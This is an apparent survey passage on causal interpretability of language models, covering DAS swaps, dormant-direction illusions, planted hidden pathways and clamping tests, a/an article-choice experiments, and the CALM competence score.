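| First B state, altered (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, altered (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

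Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is off for all four ordinary states.

One proposed safeguard is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states. In this example, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are off and the answer goes back to "B". But the safeguard moves the second altered state to the same point, which removes its effect too, even though that effect relied only on a unit that ordinary A states use. The safeguard can therefore remove genuine effects as well as false ones.

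Some harmful departures from normal behavior don't show up in the sentences a researcher tests. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", which depends partly on a number supplied by the context. The first altered state gives "C" when that number exceeds 0.75, while ordinary states give it only above 1.25. A test that used only values below 0.75 would miss this difference, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying an intervention in varied contexts.

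They also add a penalty to DAS's training that pulls each altered state towards the average of ordinary states with the intended values. For example, if a swap is meant to make the subject of "the boy with the keys" plural, the average would be over sentences in which both nouns are plural. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced how far the altered states departed from ordinary ones without reducing the success rate of the swaps. However, the penalty shrinks harmless and harmful departures alike, and a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

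Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. An unusual pathway may not matter to a researcher who only wants to show that an edit can control the model's output, but it should matter to one who wants to show how the model normally chooses a verb.

### A swap through a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gave an early example of this problem for DAS. A swap needs a direction whose value differs between the two sentences and can affect the answer, but these properties can come from two unrelated directions. The value along a disconnected direction differs between the sentences but has no effect on the rest of the model. The value along a dormant direction could affect the answer but is the same in both sentences. A swap along the sum of the two uses the difference in the disconnected direction to change the value along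 the dormant one.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first entry is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number to the output. If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) changes the base's hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as expected, even though the swap left the third entry unchanged.

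Real models have many disconnected directions. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains an MLP block, which expands a token's vector to 3,072 entries and then compresses the result to 768. The expanded vector can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a swap in GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, then repeat one of the names and break off, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is "Mary", and earlier work had found that the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained DAS to change this position information at two places: inside the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the hidden state after that layer. The effect is the fall in the correct name's lead over the other name,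 as a share of the original lead:

| Place | DAS direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, one direction had a large effect, but swapping the entire vector slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the hidden state passed both checks. For that direction, Makelov and colleagues treated a part as disconnected if the three attention heads known to matter most for this task could not read it.

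Testing on new words would not have exposed the problem, because the test sentences already used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even stronger effect.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that ordinary hidden states vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part too.

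They illustrate this with the copying network, where the correct direction for the third entry is plainly its own, (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change, so by this standard the test rejects the correct direction.

The 20% comes partly from the vector's length, which is only 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define their swaps with directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the misleading direction, (0.71, 0.71, 0), because the output uses only the part of any direction that is parallel to (0, 2, 1). The rescaled test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, since a change of axes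 makes the two directions trade roles. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the block's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also object that the swap in the MLP block changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. They point out that a fall in the lead can look large when the lead was tiny. If the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead has halved, but the answer is the same. The lead here was much larger, with the correct name originally ahead by about 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% would reduce this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components usually contribute to one answer.

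Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make GPT-2 XL output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. Both found that DAS changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases when applied to the hidden state after layer 8, but rarely when applied inside the MLP block. The −8% result for the whole vector is the most informative evidence about where GPT-2 normally keeps this information, whatever one calls the direction.

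*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same comparison between a learned swap and a swap of the whole vector. It notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues trust has a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% against 123.6%), so a modestly larger effect does not prove that there is a dormant pathway. It adds that a swap along one direction never moves the hidden state further than a swap of the whole vector. Checking the size of the edit therefore can't rule out a dormant pathway.

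### A flexible enough mapping fits anything

DAS assumes that a feature lies along straight directions in the hidden state. If the model encodes the feature in a more complicated way, the researcher can replace the rotation in DAS with an invertible neural network. The researcher uses this network to convert the hidden state into new coordinates, swaps some of them and converts the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this can go badly wrong. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, some mapping will make any algorithm for a task match any network that solves it, with every swap giving the answer the algorithm requires. The proof makes five assumptions:

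- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice but acknowledge that the second and third can fail. The result makes sense because, under the second assumption, the hidden state still identifies the whole input. A complicated mapping can use this to compute the answer itself, then choose a hidden state that makes the network produce it. The mapping then implements the algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from a perfect score.

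Beyond the theorem, they ran experiments on a similar task with two names, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible mapping, swaps gave the expected answer 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. With a linear mapping, swaps came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their success rate roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. But linear mappings sometimes did better than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task.

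The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that one could learn it from limited data and apply it to new sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping did poorly on the new names. Testing with new words therefore guards well against this problem, although it did not expose the dormant direction in GPT-2.

They recommend linear mappings when there is reason to think the model encodes the feature linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to trade the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do so. Large probes that memorised random labels created the same difficulty.

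### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions used the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task was agreement, which meant choosing "are" or "is" after prompts like "The keys near the cabinet". The other was choosing "he" or "she" after prompts like "The king from Paris said that".

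Each planted unit has the form:

a = max(0, u·x − b)

Here x is the input to a later MLP block, u is a direction, and b is a threshold slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every benchmark prompt and does not affect the model's normal answers. An intervention that pushes x past the threshold turns it on, and it then pushes towards one of the answers. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in one of four ways:

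- They added new units that were normally silent.
- They connected the units to one existing neuron that affects the answer.
- They spread the units' output over 64 existing neurons.
- They spread it over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual.

The researchers labeled an intervention by repeating it with the planted units switched off. They counted it as a wrong-mechanism success if it had originally produced the expected answer and the answer changed back when the units were off. The study covers about 1.4 million interventions.

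Measuring how far the altered hidden state is from ordinary ones failed to identify wrong-mechanism successes. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest ordinary state had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to ordinary states than genuine successes were. Across both tasks, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, normal-looking shift in the hidden state change the answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger shift.

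### Clamping the later neurons

Their own test looks at what happens after the edit. They first record each later neuron's range in ordinary runs that give the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. Then they repeat the intervention, but force every neuron back to the edge of its range if it goes outside. The hidden-pathway contribution is:

HPC = max(0, m − m_clamped) / M

Here m is the chosen answer's lead over the alternative after the intervention, m_clamped is that answer's lead with the clamps on, and M is the median lead in ordinary runs. Suppose M is 4, the intervention puts "lock" ahead of "locks" by 5, and clamping reduces that lead to 1. HPC is then (5 − 1)/4 = 1, which means clamping reduced the lead by as much as the median lead in ordinary runs.

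These are AUROC scores for finding wrong-mechanism successes among all successful interventions:

| Model and task | One existing neuron: distance | One existing neuron: clamping | Unusual combination: clamping | Unusual combination: projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2, pronouns | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
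| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Clamping works well when the planted pathway drives individual neurons outside their normal range. This is partly by design, since clamping a new silent unit switches it off. Clamping usually fails when each neuron stays within its range. Projecting each layer's activity towards the 30 most similar ordinary examples before clamping helps in the larger models, but not for pronouns in Qwen. Projection can also remove genuine effects, as the four-entry example showed.

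The scores are too uncertain to justify two decimal places. The 0.99 for GPT-2 is based on only 14 wrong-mechanism successes. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 setup on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and one detector's AUROC changed by 0.21.

### DAS and the planted pathways

DAS found the planted pathways easily. On the pronoun task, when these pathways visibly affected single neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on them. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. DAS searches for any direction that produces the expected answer, so it can find an easier pathway instead of the one the model normally uses.

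Liu and Chen also trained a restricted version of DAS that could not use the main directions of variation in the hidden state or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. If those directions contained all the genuine information, any success by the restricted version would be suspect. On the pronoun task, it still changed 12% to 26% of GPT-2's answers, and all of these changes came mainly through the visible planted pathways.

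In GPT-2, they then added a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers. For ordinary DAS on pronouns, this cut the share of successes that depended on visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, which succeeded less often and still used the planted pathways in at least 92% of its remaining successes.

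### Unmodified models

These experiments show what can happen when a hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often real models have one. Liu and Chen so applied the clamping test to the same models without planted units and counted a success as suspicious if HPC was above 1. At most 0.8% of successes were suspicious on any task, whether the edit used ordinary DAS, a swap of the whole vector, or group averages.

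Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded 2,232 times when only the main direction of variation and the original DAS direction were forbidden, and none of those successes was suspicious. The genuine information probably extends beyond the forbidden directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns were suspicious. All the suspicious successes came from edits at the prompt's last token, where ordinary DAS had only 2 out of 808.

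Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because there is no known answer to check them against. Clamping can also overstate a pathway's importance if later layers react to the clamps. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that did this, but at most 2.6% of those where only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

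### Checks a tester can run

| Check | Warning sign | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector at the same place | One direction has a large effect but the whole vector has little | Other information in the whole vector may cancel a genuine effect |
| Remove the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores | Most of the effect disappears | Good directions can have such a part, and the hidden state between layers may have none that every later component ignores |
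| Test on new words and templates | The effect disappears | A dormant direction can work for all words |
| Repeat the method on a model with random weights | Swaps succeed there too | A method that fails there can still find a wrong pathway in a trained model |
| Try the edit in varied contexts | An unrelated answer appears | Nobody can test every context |
| Clamp later neurons to their normal ranges | The answer loses most of its lead | Unusual combinations, attention heads and other token positions |

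Swapping the whole vector and testing on new words are the easiest checks. Clamping takes more work, and Liu and Chen tested it only on models that predict the next word. Using it on BERT would require recording the normal ranges at [MASK] separately for sentences where BERT predicts a singular verb and those where it predicts a plural one.

CALM edits BERT's last layer at [MASK], which carries less of this risk because only the output step follows. Like HDMI, though, it can raise the score of "lock" without changing how BERT represents the subject's number. An edit in an earlier layer is better evidence that BERT predicts the verb from the subject's number, provided the later layers respond as they do to real plural subjects.

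## A complete test on the choice between "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word, as in "a banana" and "an apple". The word's first letter usually predicts that sound, but not in "an hour" or "a university". The first sound is therefore the causal property, and the first letter is an environmental one. A model could also ignore both and memorize which article came before each word in its training text. Kim and Lee tried to distinguish these possibilities in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1b.

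They edited token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. Every layer still has to process the edit, so it can't simply make the model output "an", as an edit to the last layer could.

### Spelling against sound

Kim and Lee took their labels from usage rather than a pronouncing dictionary. They scanned up to 500,000 Wikipedia articles for tokens that directly followed "a" or "an". They kept a token if it followed either word at least 30 times in total, and the same one at least 95% of the time. They labeled the tokens that mostly followed "an" as starting with a vowel sound.

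They trained a linear probe on the embeddings of words whose first letter fits the label, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on words whose first letter does not. Then they removed the probe's direction, d, from every embedding and trained a second probe on the resulting embeddings, as in the first round of repeated projection.

| | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular words used for training | 8,934 | 8,915 | 9,873 |
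| First probe, held-out regular words (%) | 99.89 | 99.85 | 99.93 |
| First probe, exceptions | 41 of 41 | 39 of 41 | 49 of 50 |
| Second probe, held-out regular words (%) | 40.8 | 38.3 | 51.7 |
| Chance level for the second probe (%) | 61.2 | 59.4 | 56.9 |

A rule based on the first letter gets 0% of the exceptions right, and the first probe got at least 95%, so the probe did not learn spelling. Qwen's two misses were "heir" and "honors". The 41 exceptions are a small sample, and they are not all independent because some are closely related words, such as "honor" and "honors". Even so, the gap is large enough to leave little doubt.

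Consonant words outnumber vowel words by about four to one, so the chance level is not 50%, and Kim and Lee estimated it by shuffling the labels 200 times. The second probe scored below chance, possibly because the deleted direction came from all the regular words, including those that cross-validation later held out. Any signal left in the training words can then point the wrong way for the held-out words. On the exceptions, Llama's second probe scored 73.2%, but about 71% of exceptions start with a consonant sound, so always answering "consonant" would do almost as well. After the deletion, a small neural network also scored near chance on the exceptions. As far as these probes can detect, one direction carries the whole distinction.

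### Inventing a word

To find out whether the models use d, Kim and Lee adapted the "wug" test, in which Jean Berko (1958) asked children for the plurals of made-up words. Their version makes up an embedding instead of a spelling:

1. Sample a vector z from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings of the regular words.
2. Remove the part of z along d: z̃ = z − (z·d)d.
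3. Add back a chosen amount: z(α) = z̃ + αd.
4. Assign z(α) to a reserved token that never occurs in the training data, put the token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___", and ask for an English translation that begins "I saw".
5. Record P(an) − P(a), the difference between the probabilities of the two articles as the next word.

In two dimensions, suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1). Then z·d = 2, and removing the component of z along d gives z̃ = (0.8, −0.6). If consonant words average −1 along d and vowel words average 1, the consonant version of the invented word is (0.2, −1.4) and the vowel version is (1.4, 0.2). The two versions differ only along d. The Chinese sentence gives no hint about which article to use, because Chinese has no contrast like the one between "a" and "an".

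Kim and Lee did this for 500 sampled vectors and 30 values of α, from a little below the consonant average to a little above the vowel average. In all three models, P(an) − P(a) was strongly negative near the consonant average and positive near the vowel average. Almost all the invented words got "a" at the consonant average, and most got "an" at the vowel average.

The preference for "an" was weaker than the preference for "a". Kim and Lee suggest that the models have learned that "a" is more common in English. An earlier study, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, found a more extreme version of the same bias in GPT-2 Large. In about 10 million tokens of text, "an" occurred 12,000 times but was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

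### Why the word has to be new but ordinary

The model may have memorised "an apple", but it can't have stored an article for a word it never saw in training, as with the invented nouns in the agreement tests. Whatever makes it switch from "a" to "an" must apply to more than the words it has seen.

The invented embedding also has to resemble real ones, or it might activate a hidden pathway. Sampling it from the distribution of real word embeddings reduces this risk.

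Kim and Lee check the invented embeddings in two ways. In Llama, these embeddings lie on average 1.114 from the centre of the real ones, compared with 1.111 for real words. This match is nearly automatic, because a sample with the same mean and covariance has the same average squared distance from the centre. The second, more informative check is the cosine similarity between an invented word and its nearest real neighbour. It averages 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words, so the invented words are not near-copies of words like "apple". But they also lie in unusually empty parts of the space, without the close neighbours, such as plurals, that most real words have.

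A model that relied on memory could fail this kind of test. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language in which category M words always precede category N words, and category P words always precede category Q words. They then gave the models invented embeddings from the line between the centres of M and P. Early in training, the models predicted N for embeddings near M's centre and Q for those near P's centre. After very long training, the largest model gave N a very low probability even at the exact centre of M, though it still did well with words from its training. These models are tiny and deliberately overtrained, but they show that a model can succeed on familiar words and still fail on invented ones.

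However, a model can succeed without an explicit rule. Misra and Kim (2023), in *Abstraction via exemplars?*, created embeddings for invented tokens by sampling from regions where BERT's embeddings of known nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs cluster. Without further training, BERT assigned the new tokens to suitable sentences with 70% to 93% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Misra and Kim argue that abstraction can arise from a compressed record of examples. Kim and Lee are also careful to use "rule-like" only to describe how the models behave.

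### Choosing the article before the word

In the translation test, the invented word is already in the prompt, but when a model writes freely, it has to choose the article before it produces the word. Kim and Lee therefore asked whether the hidden state before the article already contains a prediction of the word that follows the article.

They used a method from Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, who showed that a single hidden state can often predict the model's output more than one token ahead. Let h be the hidden state at "ate" in "I ate an apple", where the model is about to choose "an". Kim and Lee trained a linear map,

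F(h) = Wh + b,

to predict the final hidden state at "an", from which the model predicts "apple". In late layers, the word that actually followed was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, much more often than for randomly chosen positions in similar sentences.

This figure describes favourable cases, because Kim and Lee kept only sentences in which the model's top prediction was right for both the article and the word after it. It doesn't show how often the models forecast a word in ordinary writing.

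Next, they used the map in reverse. They restricted W to rotations and reflections, so its transpose undoes it, and the direction s = Wᵀd carries d back to the position before the article. (W leaves lengths unchanged, so s still has length 1.) They then moved h along s to the average for the other article:

h′ = h − (h·s)s + αs

At the best layers, the edit changed the model's choice of article in 84% to 90% of cases. In Llama-3.3-70B, the forecast was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 45.1% at random positions. The edit changed 86.1% of the articles in that model.

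The flips are weaker evidence for the forecast than they appear. In these sentences, "an" almost always precedes a word that takes "an", so the map can predict the kind of word that follows from the model's choice of article. If it does, s may partly be the direction that separates "an" from "a" in the output. Moving along it would then change the article whatever word the model had forecast, much as HDMI can change a verb without changing the subject's number. This is consistent with the results for the 70B model, where the forecast appears earlier but steering works only in the last few layers. Comparing s with the difference between the output vectors of "an" and "a" would help test this explanation.

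Hanna and Ameisen (2026) provide better evidence in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". They examined the models with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate a model's MLP blocks. A transcoder has many units, but only a few are active at once, and each ideally corresponds to one concept. Units for "accountant" were active at "is", before the article. Switching such units off made "an" less likely. In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random units did not help.

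Hanna and Ameisen also checked whether the "accountant" units promote "an" directly. When they repeated the edits with all other units frozen, the effects were much weaker. The planned word therefore seems to influence the article mainly through later units that promote "an". The experiment with s cannot establish this kind of intermediate step.

Small models failed this test. The versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", and the smallest model to choose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it had 14 billion. Of the 458 descriptions, 353 need "a", so a model that always chooses "a" scores 77% overall despite getting every "an" case wrong. These failures are consistent with Kim and Lee's results for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, because their sentences were ones the models had already got right. A small model may choose the article to fit the next word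 when the context makes that word obvious, but default to "a" when it has to work the word out.

### Other languages

Kim and Lee repeated the invented-word test on four other choices that depend on sound:

| Language | Model | Choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | EXAONE-4.0-1.2B | Object marker "eul" or "reul" | Whether the word before it ends in a consonant |
| Turkish | Trendyol-LLM-8B | "-de/-te" or "-da/-ta" (at, in) | The preceding vowel |
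| Italian | Minerva-7B | "un" or "uno" (a) | The opening sounds of the next word |
| French | Lucie-7B | "le/la" or "l'" (the) | Whether the next word begins with a vowel sound |

In each language, moving invented words along the learned direction clearly shifted the model's top choice the expected way. In Korean and Turkish, the deciding word comes first, so there is nothing to forecast. Kim and Lee repeated the forecasting experiment in French and Italian. Editing the hidden state before the article changed 74.9% of choices in French and 66.3% in Italian.

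These results make it unlikely that the English finding is specific to one pair of words. They are less useful for separating sound from spelling, because Korean and Turkish spelling shows the deciding sound quite reliably, so there are few words like "hour" to test.

### Asking about the sound directly

An English speaker uses the sound of "hour" both to choose the article and to answer the question "Does this word begin with a vowel sound?" Kim and Lee asked the three English models this question, and a version about consonant sounds, for the same invented words. They measured P(yes) − P(no) while varying α. The effects were inconsistent and much weaker than for the article, with no steady movement towards the expected answer. They conclude that the information guiding the article is not reliably available for explicit judgements.

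Similar gaps exist elsewhere in grammar. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 models on pairs of sentences, both by comparing the probabilities each model gave the sentences and by asking it which sentence was better. Most models did well on both tests, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's κ of around 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). So a model can do well on both tests without using the same information for them.

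A failure on the explicit question is still hard to interpret. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) warns that negative results from questions about language are not conclusive. The invented words also make the question harder, because the embedding of "apple" may contain information about its letters and individual sounds, while an invented embedding is random apart from d. A model that relies on those letters and sounds to answer would have no useful information. The models' accuracy on real words like "hour" would be a helpful baseline.

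Sound information in a model's embeddings can affect its output on a task that is explicitly about sound, such as rhyming. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a linear probe to identify the sounds in a word from its embedding in Llama-3.2-1B. The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% when they trained it on random embeddings. They then asked the model for rhymes with "leet" while replacing the direction for its vowel with the direction for the vowel in "let". As they strengthened the edit, the model tended to switch to words with the new vowel.

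Other information about sound appears only after the embedding. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to tell whether two words rhyme, using pairs with different spellings. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.5% at the embeddings to 79.8% a fifth of the way through the layers. So the models have several sources of information about sound, and d may not be the one they use to answer questions about it.

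### A sound, or a class of words that take "an"?

The failure on explicit questions raises the possibility that d does not represent a sound. Kim and Lee labelled each word by the article it follows, so the probe learned to separate words that take "an" from words that take "a". "Hour" counts as a vowel word because people write "an hour". Exceptions like this one show that d does not represent spelling, but they can't show whether it represents a word's sound or the article the word takes.

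Training could also lead a model to represent the article class without any notion of sound. After "an", the model has to make thousands of words more likely and thousands of others less likely. An easy way to do this is to give all the words that take "an" a shared direction in their output vectors. The three English models use the same vectors for input and output, so this direction would also appear in their embeddings.

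Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that prediction is the main influence on such shared vectors. They compared a version of OLMo-1B with shared vectors to one with separate input and output vectors. After they aligned the spaces, the shared vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the separate output vectors and 0.525 with the separate input vectors. Sharing can't fully explain the invented-word results, because the test also worked on the French and Italian models, which keep the two sets separate.

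Plurals such as "ones" and "heirs" would help because they almost never come directly after "a" or "an", and their first letters are misleading about their first sounds. If d places "ones" with the consonant words and "heirs" with the vowel words, it would reflect more than the articles the model has seen in front of them.

French offers another test. "Homme" (man) and "héros" (hero) both begin with a vowel sound, since the "h" is silent, but French has "l'homme" and "le héros". A direction that represents the initial sound should group the two words, while a direction that represents the article should separate them. Other French choices, such as "de" or "d'", follow the same pattern as "le" or "l'". If a direction learned from one pair also controls the other, it is more general than a preference for one article.

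Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, have already tested this kind of transfer with grammatical gender. They created French nouns by averaging the embeddings of a masculine and a feminine noun, such as "bracelet" and "bague" (ring). They showed two small models one or two sentences in which the new noun had a masculine or feminine article, and updated only the embeddings. The models then tended to choose the matching form of an adjective, although less accurately for feminine nouns. In this design, the model learns the new word's gender from text and applies it to a different choice. Kim and Lee instead write the feature into the embedding themselves, so their test does not show that a model can infer an unfamiliar word's class from text.

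### What memory can still do

The invented-word test is good evidence that the models apply a general pattern when they choose an article. Memory may still play a large role with familiar words, because each word needs a position along d. A model may have learned from "an hour" that "hour" belongs with "apple". If so, the class of each word comes from memory, but the step from class to article is general. People also have to learn that the "h" in "hour" is silent.

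A model might also have separately memorised particular phrases. Later layers could recognise "apple" from the rest of its embedding and favour "an" without using d. The second probe could not have detected this, because it relies on a pattern that many words share, and a memory that applies only to "apple" does not help classify "orange".

A model could develop such memories in addition to a general pattern. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) found that, in GPT-2 small, behaviour typical of a whole class of words appeared earlier in training than behaviour specific to individual words. Frequent words might therefore depend less on the general pattern as training continues, but this still needs to be tested for articles.

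The most direct test would apply the same edit to real words. A researcher could move the embedding of "apple" along d to the consonant average, leave the rest of the embedding unchanged, and repeat the translation. If the model writes "I saw a apple", it relies on d even for a word that appears often in its training data. If it keeps "an", it must have another source for the article. Comparing common words with rare ones would show whether the model relies more on that source for common words.

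## Combining the results into a competence score

A thorough test of one model produces many results. Some show whether the model responds to a causal property, and others show whether it ignores an environmental one. Davies and colleagues designed CALM to combine results like these into a single competence score between 0 and 1.

### The definition

The score measures how well a model M agrees with a competence graph G under interventions:

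C(M | G) = average of S(M(x | do(z)), G(x | do(z)))

The average runs over inputs x and interventions do(z), where z gives new values to one or more properties. M(x | do(z)) is the model's prediction after the intervention, and G(x | do(z)) is the prediction implied by the graph. S measures how similar the two predictions are, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a single verb, S can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Longer answers need a more gradual measure, such as the share of word sequences that the two predictions have in common.

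Suppose a model always matches the verb to the nearest noun. In "the boy with the key [MASK] the door", the graph requires "lock" after do(subject = plural) and "locks" after do(nearest noun = plural). The model predicts the opposite both times and scores 0. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the same rule gives the correct answer both times, so the model scores 1. It predicts "lock" after do(subject = plural) because "keys" is plural, and "locks" after do(nearest noun = singular) because the nearest noun is now singular. If every combination of singular and plural nouns is equally common, the model averages 0.5, so a score of 0.5 on this task does not indicate partial competence.

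### From the definition to a measurement

Davies and colleagues measured the score on 14 tasks from LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-gap prompts. Each task covers one relation from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. In the IsA task, for instance, the answer to "A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light" is "device". Other tasks cover what something is part of, what people use it for and where they find it.

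Each task has one causal property, which is its own relation. The other 13 relations count as environmental. A relation has the value 1 in its own prompts and 0 in all others. The intervention do(Z_j = 0) is meant to make the hidden state encode that relation j does not hold.

The graph shows which relation should matter, but not which word should replace "device" when the intervention removes the IsA relation. Davies and colleagues therefore compare each new prediction with the model's original one. Any word outside the original prediction counts as correct if the intervention targets the causal relation, but only the original words count if it targets one of the other 13 relations.

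A prediction here is the set of the model's k most probable words, and the similarity is the share of those words that match. With n prompts and m = 14 relations, the computed score is:

score = (1 / nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ overlap(M(xᵢ | do(Zⱼ = 0)), G(xᵢ | do(Zⱼ = 0)))

Suppose k = 4 and the original words for the laser prompt are "device", "machine", "tool" and "lens". After the intervention on IsA, they are "machine", "light", "beam" and "star". Three of the four are new, so this intervention scores 0.75. After the intervention on PartOf, they are "device", "tool", "machine" and "light". Three of the four are among the original words, so this intervention also scores 0.75.

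Davies and colleagues repeat the calculation for every k from 1 to 10 and average the results. They also restrict the model's answers to words that are correct for at least one prompt in the task. This avoids penalising the model for a reasonable answer that the dataset doesn't list, such as "mammal" where the dataset has "animal".

Comparing a model with its own original prediction can give a very different score from comparing it with the correct answer. Here are both versions for four simple agreement rules, with one intervention on the subject and one on the nearest noun in each sentence:

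| The model's rule | Score against the correct verb | Score against its own original prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Match the subject | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Match the nearest noun | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Always use the singular verb | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Use the opposite number from the subject | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The computed version is better at exposing the nearest-noun rule, which scores 0 on every sentence instead of being right half the time by coincidence. But Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the computed score ignores the correct answers, so a model that gets every verb wrong can have a perfect score, as the last row shows. The score measures whether predictions depend on the right property, so it is meaningful only alongside the model's accuracy.

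### How it differs from interchange intervention accuracy

Davies and colleagues adapted their score from interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Both measures compare a model with a graph under interventions. The main difference is that IIA gets the new value by copying part of the hidden state from another sentence, while CALM uses a probe to write the value into the hidden state directly.

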